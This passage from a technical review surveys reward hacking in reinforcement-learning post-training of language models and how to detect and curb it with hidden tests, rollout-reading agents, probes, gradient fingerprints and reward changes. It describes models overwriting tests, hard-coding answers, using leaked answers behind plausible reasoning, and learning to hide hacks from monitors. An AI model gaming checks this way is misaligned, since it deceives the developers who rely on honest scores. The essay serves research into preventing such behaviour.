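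The update works on log-odds. Let Δ be the amount by which training has so far changed the log-odds of a correct answer, or of a hack, relative to "other" on one problem. Without a term that smooths the updates over time, the rule is

Δ_new = Δ + η(AΔ + b)

The term b is a direct push, while A strengthens or weakens the change that has already built up, so growth can speed up or slow down. Both terms depend on the outcomes in the current batch. Each correct or hacking answer contributes in proportion to its advantage, and learned coefficients set how much it affects each behaviour on each problem. A rewarded hack on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on all the others, and a correct solution can likewise make solving more likely.

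Solving and hacking compete because the probabilities of solving, hacking and failing must add up to 1. Suppose a model starts with 20% correct answers and 0.1% hacks on a problem. If training raises the log-odds of solving by 1 and of hacking by 5, both relative to failing, correct answers rise to 36% and hacks to 10%. If only the log-odds of hacking then rise by another 3, hacks reach 69% and correct answers fall to 13%, even though no update made solving less likely relative to failing.

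The full dataset has 325 runs under 33 recipes, with more than 19.3 million answers. For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to only ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. Its predictions had an average error of 11.3% and a rank correlation of 0.85 with the observed onsets. Predictions from five real runs of each recipe did worse, with an average error of 24% and a correlation of 0.67.

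Excluding the low-learning-rate recipe, where neither method made any error, the average error is about 13% for SimHack and 27% for the real runs. Part of SimHack's advantage also comes from having more runs, since the median of 100 simulated runs is steadier than the median of five real ones. Even so, coefficients learned from a small model carried over to a model about seven times as large, though both came from the same family and trained on the same problems.

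The training recipe also mattered in the real runs, where sampling up to 64 answers per problem instead of 16 made hacking start earlier. Larger groups of answers give a rare hack more chances to appear, and GRPO's formula may also reinforce it more strongly. If one answer in a group of G is a successful hack and all the others fail, the hack's advantage is √(G − 1). Each hack contributes less to the update in a larger group, because the update averages over more answers, but there are more hacks to reinforce. Going from 16 answers to 64 roughly doubles the total push towards a very rare hack at each step.

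Putting easy problems first also made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when correct answers are rare and compete little with hacking. This is compatible with Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems delayed hacking, because they made the whole training set easier, while an easy-first order only rearranges the same problems. Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to design four schedules meant to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average under these schedules than under four ordinary ones, so its onset depends on the schedule as well as on the model and the loophole.

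SimHack gives some support to the idea of a shared dynamic, since one form of update describes both correct answers and hacks well enough to make useful predictions. But it learns separate coefficients for the two, so the same equation could describe a hack that spreads quickly to every problem and a solution that hardly spreads at all. The headline accuracy also covers only the onset of hacking, so it does not show that SimHack could predict a sudden gain in solving, such as the one on HAS.

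A stricter test would fit both behaviours with the same coefficients and measure how much worse the predictions become. If the predictions barely changed, solving and hacking would be following the same course in a strong sense. If they became much worse, the separately fitted coefficients would show where the behaviours differ. Based on the equation for M problems, the first thing to check would be how each behaviour spreads from one problem to another.

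### Why a higher starting rate can come with a later onset

In Deng and colleagues' runs, a model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach onset, but in Prime Intellect's story experiment, rarer words generally took longer to spread. These findings are compatible because Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word, keeping the same model and story prompt, so every word faced much the same competition. Deng and colleagues compared different starting models, which can also differ in how often they solve the problems, which problems they hack and how easily the hack spreads.

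The starting rates also measure different things. The company counted stories that contained the rewarded word, all of which earned the bonus. Deng and colleagues also count failed hacks, which earn no more than a failed honest attempt. Suppose one model tries to hack in 1% of its answers and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, while another tries in 0.2% and always succeeds. The first has the higher hacking rate, but the second produces four times as many hacks that earn reward.

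The starting rate of successful hacks, compared with the rate of correct answers on the same problems, would be a better predictor of onset. Deng and colleagues could test this with the answers they sampled before training. They would only need to separate the hacks that passed from those that failed.

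## How to tell wanted from unwanted strategies during training

An alarm for sharp rises in training reward would have gone off both when one model learned to solve the HAS factory problems and when another learned to overwrite the LeetCode tests. It would have missed slower hacks, such as the rigid format in CHERRL. A better threshold would not help, because a hack and a solution that earn the same reward can produce the same reward curve. Telling them apart requires information beyond the reward, which can come from a more reliable check, the text of the answers or the model's internals.

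### A more reliable check

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward looked healthy while the model got worse. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions with a search tool. The reward was the sum of five parts. The main part measured word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The other four rewarded answers that matched the retrieved text and penalised frequent searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. These four counted whether or not the answer was right.

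At step 500, the model's answers matched the reference exactly on 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 that had fallen to 19.9%, although the training score was about 0.50. Verma writes that the model had learned to look busy, but by then it made only about one search per question, so it may instead have been avoiding the penalties for searching. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was the cause and doubled it, but the run collapsed again.

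A fall of 6.9 points could be chance if the checkpoints were tested on too few questions. The project at first compared checkpoints on about 216 questions, 36 from each of six datasets. Two equally good checkpoints, each tested on its own random sample of that size, would differ by at least 6.9 points about 9% of the time. With the 500 questions per dataset that Verma later adopted, a fall that large would almost never happen by chance. The later collapse suggests that the decline was real, but someone deciding at step 1,000 whether to stop training would not have known about the collapse.

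In Verma's runs, training curves lagged behind the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so Verma advises against stopping a run because of a short flat stretch. The LeetCode hack took hold in only 80 to 100 steps, so a held-out test every 100 steps could miss its whole rise.

Verma's remedy was to make the four extra parts of the reward depend on correctness:

reward = f + f × σ(f) × (sum of the other parts)

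Here f is the word overlap, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function. The multiplier f × σ(f) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an overlap of one half and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A completely wrong answer that used to get a reward of 0.3 for good search habits now gets nothing. Verma reports that this stopped the hacking, but warns that if nearly every answer scores zero, the multiplier also removes the rewards for good habits. The multiplier would not have helped on LeetCode, where the hack makes wrong answers score as correct.

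For the same reason, testing on new problems is not enough. The LeetCode hack also worked on problems outside the training set, because those had the same loophole. The test has to use a check that is harder to exploit than the one used in training.

Hidden tests are one way to tell wanted from unwanted strategies in code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and withheld about 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents were finished products, but hidden tests work the same way for models in training. In total, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristics, meaning programs that handle many cases without solving the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

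Hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristics, which passed every test because the hidden tests came from the same narrow collection as the visible ones. Some hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to passing programs would overlook them. Overlooking them matters less for the reward, since a failed hack earns none, but early failed attempts can show that a model has started trying to hack the tests.

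A supervisor who knows the loophole can tell wanted from unwanted strategies more clearly by closing it. Wu and Tang measured hacking when the model had write access to the tests and problem-solving when it didn't, so neither result could distort the other. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, applied a similar idea to mathematics prompts that contained the right answer disguised as a problem number. They replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and asked the model again. If the model still solved the problem, they counted its original answer as honest, and if it failed, they counted that answer as a hack. This test works even when the written reasoning looks sound, but someone first has to suspect that the prompt leaks the answer.

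### Reading the rollouts

Someone who doesn't know the loophole can still look for changes in a model's answers during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests a detection agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. The agent can see each rollout's prompt, answer, score and grading criteria, but not the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones to identify a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread.

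Over CHERRL's six hacked runs, the best version of the agent's estimates of when hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps. Of these, 82 came from the rigid-format run, where the hack spread so slowly that its onset could fall anywhere between steps 301 and 443, depending on which reasonable threshold is used. Monitors that judged answers one at a time missed three of the six hacks, whether or not they could see the scores. A blessing at the end of one health answer looks harmless, and only comparing answers over time shows that it has become routine.

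We can learn little about false alarms from these results, because all six runs contained a hack. A legitimate improvement also makes late answers differ from early ones, and the agent would have to recognise that the difference is harmless. The agent also had late answers in which the hack was already common, so it can date a hack afterwards but might not notice one in time to stop it. All six runs used the same 4-billion-parameter model, each with one planted flaw.

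When hacks are still rare early in training, most of the answers flagged by a live monitor can be false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. If hacks make up 0.1% of rollouts, fewer than 2% of the flagged answers are hacks. If hacks make up 20% of rollouts, about 82% of the flagged answers are hacks. A rise in the number of flags is therefore more informative than any single flag, but it becomes clear only once the hack has started to spread.

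Wong and colleagues went further and used monitors to change the reward on the LeetCode task, penalising answers flagged either by a large language model acting as judge or by a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. In most runs, the model still hacked. Models trained with the judge were only slightly better at solving problems honestly than before training, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

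They also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, even where the real ones had scored higher before training. Four judges with similar accuracy before training gave different results in training. The model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with the best judge, compared with 12.7% after training with the judge used in most experiments. A monitor's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work during training, when the answers change. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide a hack instead of giving it up.

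The simulated monitors show how much accuracy a penalty needs. An answer earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing, and a flag costs 3. If the monitor is right with probability a about hacks and honest answers alike, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability c, the average rewards are

hack: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3c − 3(1 − a)

With a monitor that is 90% accurate and a solving rate of 35%, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt 1.25, which are the figures Wong and colleagues give. Setting the two equal shows that honesty pays better when

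a > 1 − c/2

The monitor has to be right more than 90% of the time when the model solves 20% of the problems, and more than 70% of the time when it solves 60%. Easier problems therefore lower the accuracy a monitor needs, and they also delay the hack, as they did in the unmonitored runs. The calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random. If it always misses a certain kind of hack, that hack still gets the full reward of 3.5.

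Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. In one, the model answered patients' questions and could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. With a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier questions, this hack became 23.2 percentage points less common than without a monitor, with no loss of performance. In the other, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing details. The improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. The probe caught about 30% of the invented details that appeared as hacking rose sharply, compared with 68% of those in its training data.

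### Looking inside the model

A model's written answer can look honest even when the model has taken a shortcut, so researchers have also looked for signs of hacking in the model's activations. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming, with one sentence in each pair describing gaming a measure and the other describing doing the job properly. They averaged the differences between the model's activations for the two sentences to get a "shortcut" direction, and they score each rollout by how far its activations lie along it.

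This score separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 97.0, which means a randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen non-hack 97% of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and coding style reached only 51 to 57, where 50 is chance. The average score rose with the hacking rate but stayed level when the model had no write access to the tests.

That level curve is encouraging, since ordinary progress did not raise the score. But the runs without reward hacking did not include a sudden jump like the one on HAS. A model that suddenly discovers a formula to replace a long search has also found a shortcut, though one its programmers would welcome, and the score might rise then too. Taking the same measurement during such a jump would show whether it does.

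Wu and Tang used the score in training, in a method they call Advantage Modification. They standardise the scores within each group of rollouts, so that z is the number of standard deviations by which a rollout exceeds the group's average. In the more successful version, a rollout with a positive z has its reward r changed to

r × (1 − 2σ(z))

before GRPO computes the advantages. Since σ(z) is at least one half when z is positive, every rollout above the average loses its entire reward or ends up below zero. At z = 1, a reward of 3.5 becomes about −1.6. The method always penalises part of the group, even when nobody is hacking.

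The paper describes taking the score from the last token of the prompt, but all rollouts in a group share that prompt, so they would all get the same score. Presumably the researchers used a token from the answer instead.

The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini. Despite its harshness, the penalty barely affected honest learning. When there was no loophole, the model trained with the penalty solved 15.0% of problems, almost the same as the model trained without it.

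| Training | Hacking rate | Problems solved with the loophole closed |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Shortcut direction removed while generating answers | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Loophole closed from the start | 2.5% | 15.2% |

Advantage Modification recovered most of the lost ability, but a quarter of answers were still reward hacks. In Qwen3-4B, it reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised honest solving from 11.5% to 20.1%. The judge, given a general instruction that did not mention rewritten tests, came fairly close to Advantage Modification's hacking rate.

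Wang and colleagues use gradients instead of activations. For each answer, they compute how the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely, and compress the result into a short list of numbers called a "fingerprint". They sort the fingerprints into two clusters, then have a strong language model inspect the 16 answers nearest the centre of each and decide which cluster contains the hacks.

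On logic and programming problems, this method reached an F1 score of around 80%. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks that get flagged. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming. Gabor and colleagues' language-model judges found nearly all the clear hacks, but they were looking for hard-coded answers, which are visible in the program. Wang and colleagues' models instead used leaked answers while writing plausible reasoning.

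On mathematics, the fingerprints also picked out hacks from the first checkpoints, well before hacking became dominant at about step 20. They worked less well once more than 90% of rollouts were hacks, because the clustering method favours groups of similar size. A run without any hacks would also produce two clusters, perhaps an old method and a new one, so deciding which strategies are wanted still requires inspecting the clusters.

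The fingerprints can separate hacks from solutions, which they could not do if reinforcing each one changed the parameters in the same way. The same update rule therefore moves the model in different directions in the two cases. This bears on the shared dynamic because Moya and colleagues' condition for the spread of a hack depends on how much the parameter changes that favour hacks differ from those that favour solutions.

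### Drift in the direction of the updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues, a different team from SimHack's, report in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) that hacking also changes the direction in which a model's parameters move during training. They build on *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), which splits the total change in each weight matrix into components and tests how much of a reasoning gain comes from the largest. According to their summary of that paper, the largest component accounts for much of the gain and moves along a nearly straight path.

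Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with leaked answers and compared the main direction of change at step 20 with the one at step 80. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average similarity was around 0.8 in a clean run. It was roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers.

This drift does not establish that hacking follows a different dynamic from reasoning, because a reasoning jump might produce the same drift if the model dropped one method for another. The hacking run's reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so hacking took over between the two points compared, steps 20 and 80. The clean run apparently had no such change of strategy, which makes it the wrong control.

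The gap between the two runs could come just from how much the model learned after step 20, with no special property of hacks. If everything learned after step 20 is at right angles to the change up to that step, the similarity is 0.8 when the later change is 0.75 times as large as the first, and 0.6 when it is 1.33 times as large. Measuring the drift on HAS from before to after its jump would test this explanation. Even if hacks do cause extra drift, two behaviours can follow the same course of growth while changing different parameters.

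The finding still led to a remedy. Deng, Huang and colleagues first trained the model briefly on clean worked examples and identified the main directions in which its weights changed. They then let reinforcement learning change the weights only along those directions. The table gives the true reward, measured without the leak. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Training | Highest | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
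|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One direction allowed | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five directions allowed | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten directions allowed | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With a single direction, the training reward did not reach the hacking level within 400 steps. With five or ten directions, the model did not hack until about step 200, and its best performance was somewhat higher. This is a preliminary study of one small model and one kind of leak. The method also needs clean examples, and it could hold back any strategy missing from them, including a good one.

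### What blunt remedies cost

The same concern applies to any remedy that slows discovery in general. Sampling fewer rollouts gives both rare hacks and rare solutions fewer chances to appear. Lowering the learning rate or making the model's answers less varied should have similar effects. Stopping every run at its first sharp rise would have ended the HAS run just as the model learned to solve the task.

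Penalties can also be too strong. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score and gave it twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers. Weak penalties were no better, since the model kept hacking despite them. Dropping flagged rollouts from the update is gentler, but the model then can't learn from honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake. A monitor that tends to flag whatever looks unusual will flag new solutions more often than familiar ones, just when the new ones are rare and most need reinforcement.

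Remedies aimed at the hack avoid much of this problem. Correcting the checker removes the reward for hacking but keeps the reward for solving. Changing the problems can also help. In Wong and colleagues' runs, models trained on easier problems ended up about 4 percentage points better at solving problems honestly, even among those that hacked. Deng and colleagues delayed hacking by changing the order of problems, but no one has tested whether this also delays a jump like the one on HAS.

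### A pass rate that jumps from 20% to 60%

Suppose a model is learning to write programs, and within 50 steps the share of its programs that pass the training tests rises from 20% to 60%. The model may now solve 60% of the problems, it may still solve 20% and hack another 40%, or it may solve 40% and hack 20%. The table shows roughly what to expect in each case, assuming that the hack works on every problem and that new skill carries over to new problems.

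| Test | New skill | Hack | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems, same checker | 60% pass | 60% pass | 60% pass |
| Saved answers, stricter tests | Nearly 60% pass | About 20% pass | About 40% pass |
| New problems, loophole closed | About 60% solved | 20% solved or fewer | 40% solved or fewer |
| Reading the passing answers | Nearly all are real solutions | Two thirds use a trick | One third use a trick |
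| Shortcut score of passing answers | Probably unchanged | High in about two thirds | High in about one third |
| Repeat from before the jump, loophole closed | Jump returns | No jump | Smaller jump |

Testing the model on new problems with the old checker doesn't help the supervisor distinguish wanted from unwanted strategies, although it is the easiest test to set up. Stricter tests are the best place to start because the supervisor can run them on answers the model has already written. Re-scoring those answers also avoids the sampling noise that new ones would add.

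Programs written without hacking sometimes fail strict tests too, so the supervisor should also run the strict tests on answers from before the jump. Suppose 20% of those answers passed the training tests and 17% passed the strict ones, so that 85% of the answers that passed the training tests were sound. If 60% pass the training tests after the jump, a pure gain in skill should give a strict pass rate of about 51%. A strict pass rate near 50% would therefore not be evidence of hacking, but one near 20% would be hard to explain without it.

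The next step is to read the answers that pass the old tests and fail the new ones. If they all contain the same few lines, the loophole is probably obvious, and the supervisor can close it and test the model again. If they fail for different reasons, the training tests probably cover too little, and the model may have picked up careless habits without finding a general trick. In that case the errors may not spread, just as they didn't in Zhang's runs with weak Python tests.

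After a hack takes over, the model can solve fewer problems than it did before, which is why the table includes "or fewer". A low score with the loophole closed could mean that the model has lost the skill or that it just keeps trying the hack. Asking it to solve the problem without touching the tests might help distinguish the two.

A single answer can also combine wanted and unwanted strategies. Some answers in the LeetCode runs solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. Strict tests would count these as successes, and only reading the program would reveal the overwriting. Overwriting the tests doesn't lower the score when the solution is correct, but on a harder problem it would earn reward without a solution.

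Repeating the run with the loophole closed takes the most compute of these tests, but it is the most direct because it shows whether the jump depends on the loophole. It needs several repeats, since even runs with the same settings can jump at quite different steps. If several runs with the loophole open jump and several with it closed don't, the loophole is the cause. A small jump in both groups would suggest a mixture of wanted and unwanted strategies.

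### Strategies whose status is disputed

All these tests depend on people agreeing about what counts as a hack. Gabor and colleagues found cases where they might not. In one problem, the checker required a particular number of decimal places for each answer, with no rule given for it. Claude Code calculated the result properly, compared it with the known test answers and printed the matching one in the expected format. GPT-5, acting as judge, classified this as hacking. The researchers disagreed because the program had solved the problem and hard-coded only the format.

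Nine of their 154 problems were ambiguous, meaning that the checker rejected some valid answers or contained tests that broke the problem's own rules. The agents hard-coded test answers far more often on these:

| Agent | Hard-coding, 145 clear problems | Hard-coding, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI | 0% | 22.2% |

Because there are only nine problems, each percentage in the last column represents two to four cases, but the contrast is large. On some of these problems, an honest program had almost no chance of passing. Hard-coding in those cases still fails to solve the problem as stated, but it is weaker evidence of a tendency to cheat than hard-coding on a fair problem. There is even less reason to condemn an agent that corrects a faulty test so that it accepts all valid answers.

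Heuristics are disputed for another reason. A program that searches small inputs thoroughly and returns 0 for large ones may be the best the model can do, or it may exploit the knowledge that the tests mostly expect 0. GPT-5 labelled 4.5% of one Claude model's submissions as hacking under a strict definition, and 25.3% when heuristics also counted. In the example above, the broader definition could classify a gain in skill as a mixture of skill and hacking.

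The same question arises outside programming when a model guesses. Wang and colleagues count a multiple-choice answer as a hack if the letter is right but the reasoning does not support it. This fits the definition used here, since the check rewards the letter when the task was to reason. But a single answer cannot show whether the model guessed well once or has learned a strategy that will spread, such as always picking the most common letter.

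A useful test for hard-coding is whether the program works on every input the problem allows. A table of stored answers is legitimate if the problem has only twelve possible inputs and the table covers them all, but it is a hack if the problem allows any input and the table covers only the three printed in the prompt. For heuristics, the developer has to decide in advance whether partial solutions are acceptable, or else count them separately, so that the measured hacking rate doesn't depend on each judge's opinion.

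Ambiguous problems deserve attention during training even if they are rare. If no honest program can pass and a single rollout passes by hard-coding, GRPO reinforces that rollout strongly, and no correct answer is reinforced alongside it. Correcting or removing such problems prevents this without anyone having to decide whether hard-coding was justified there.
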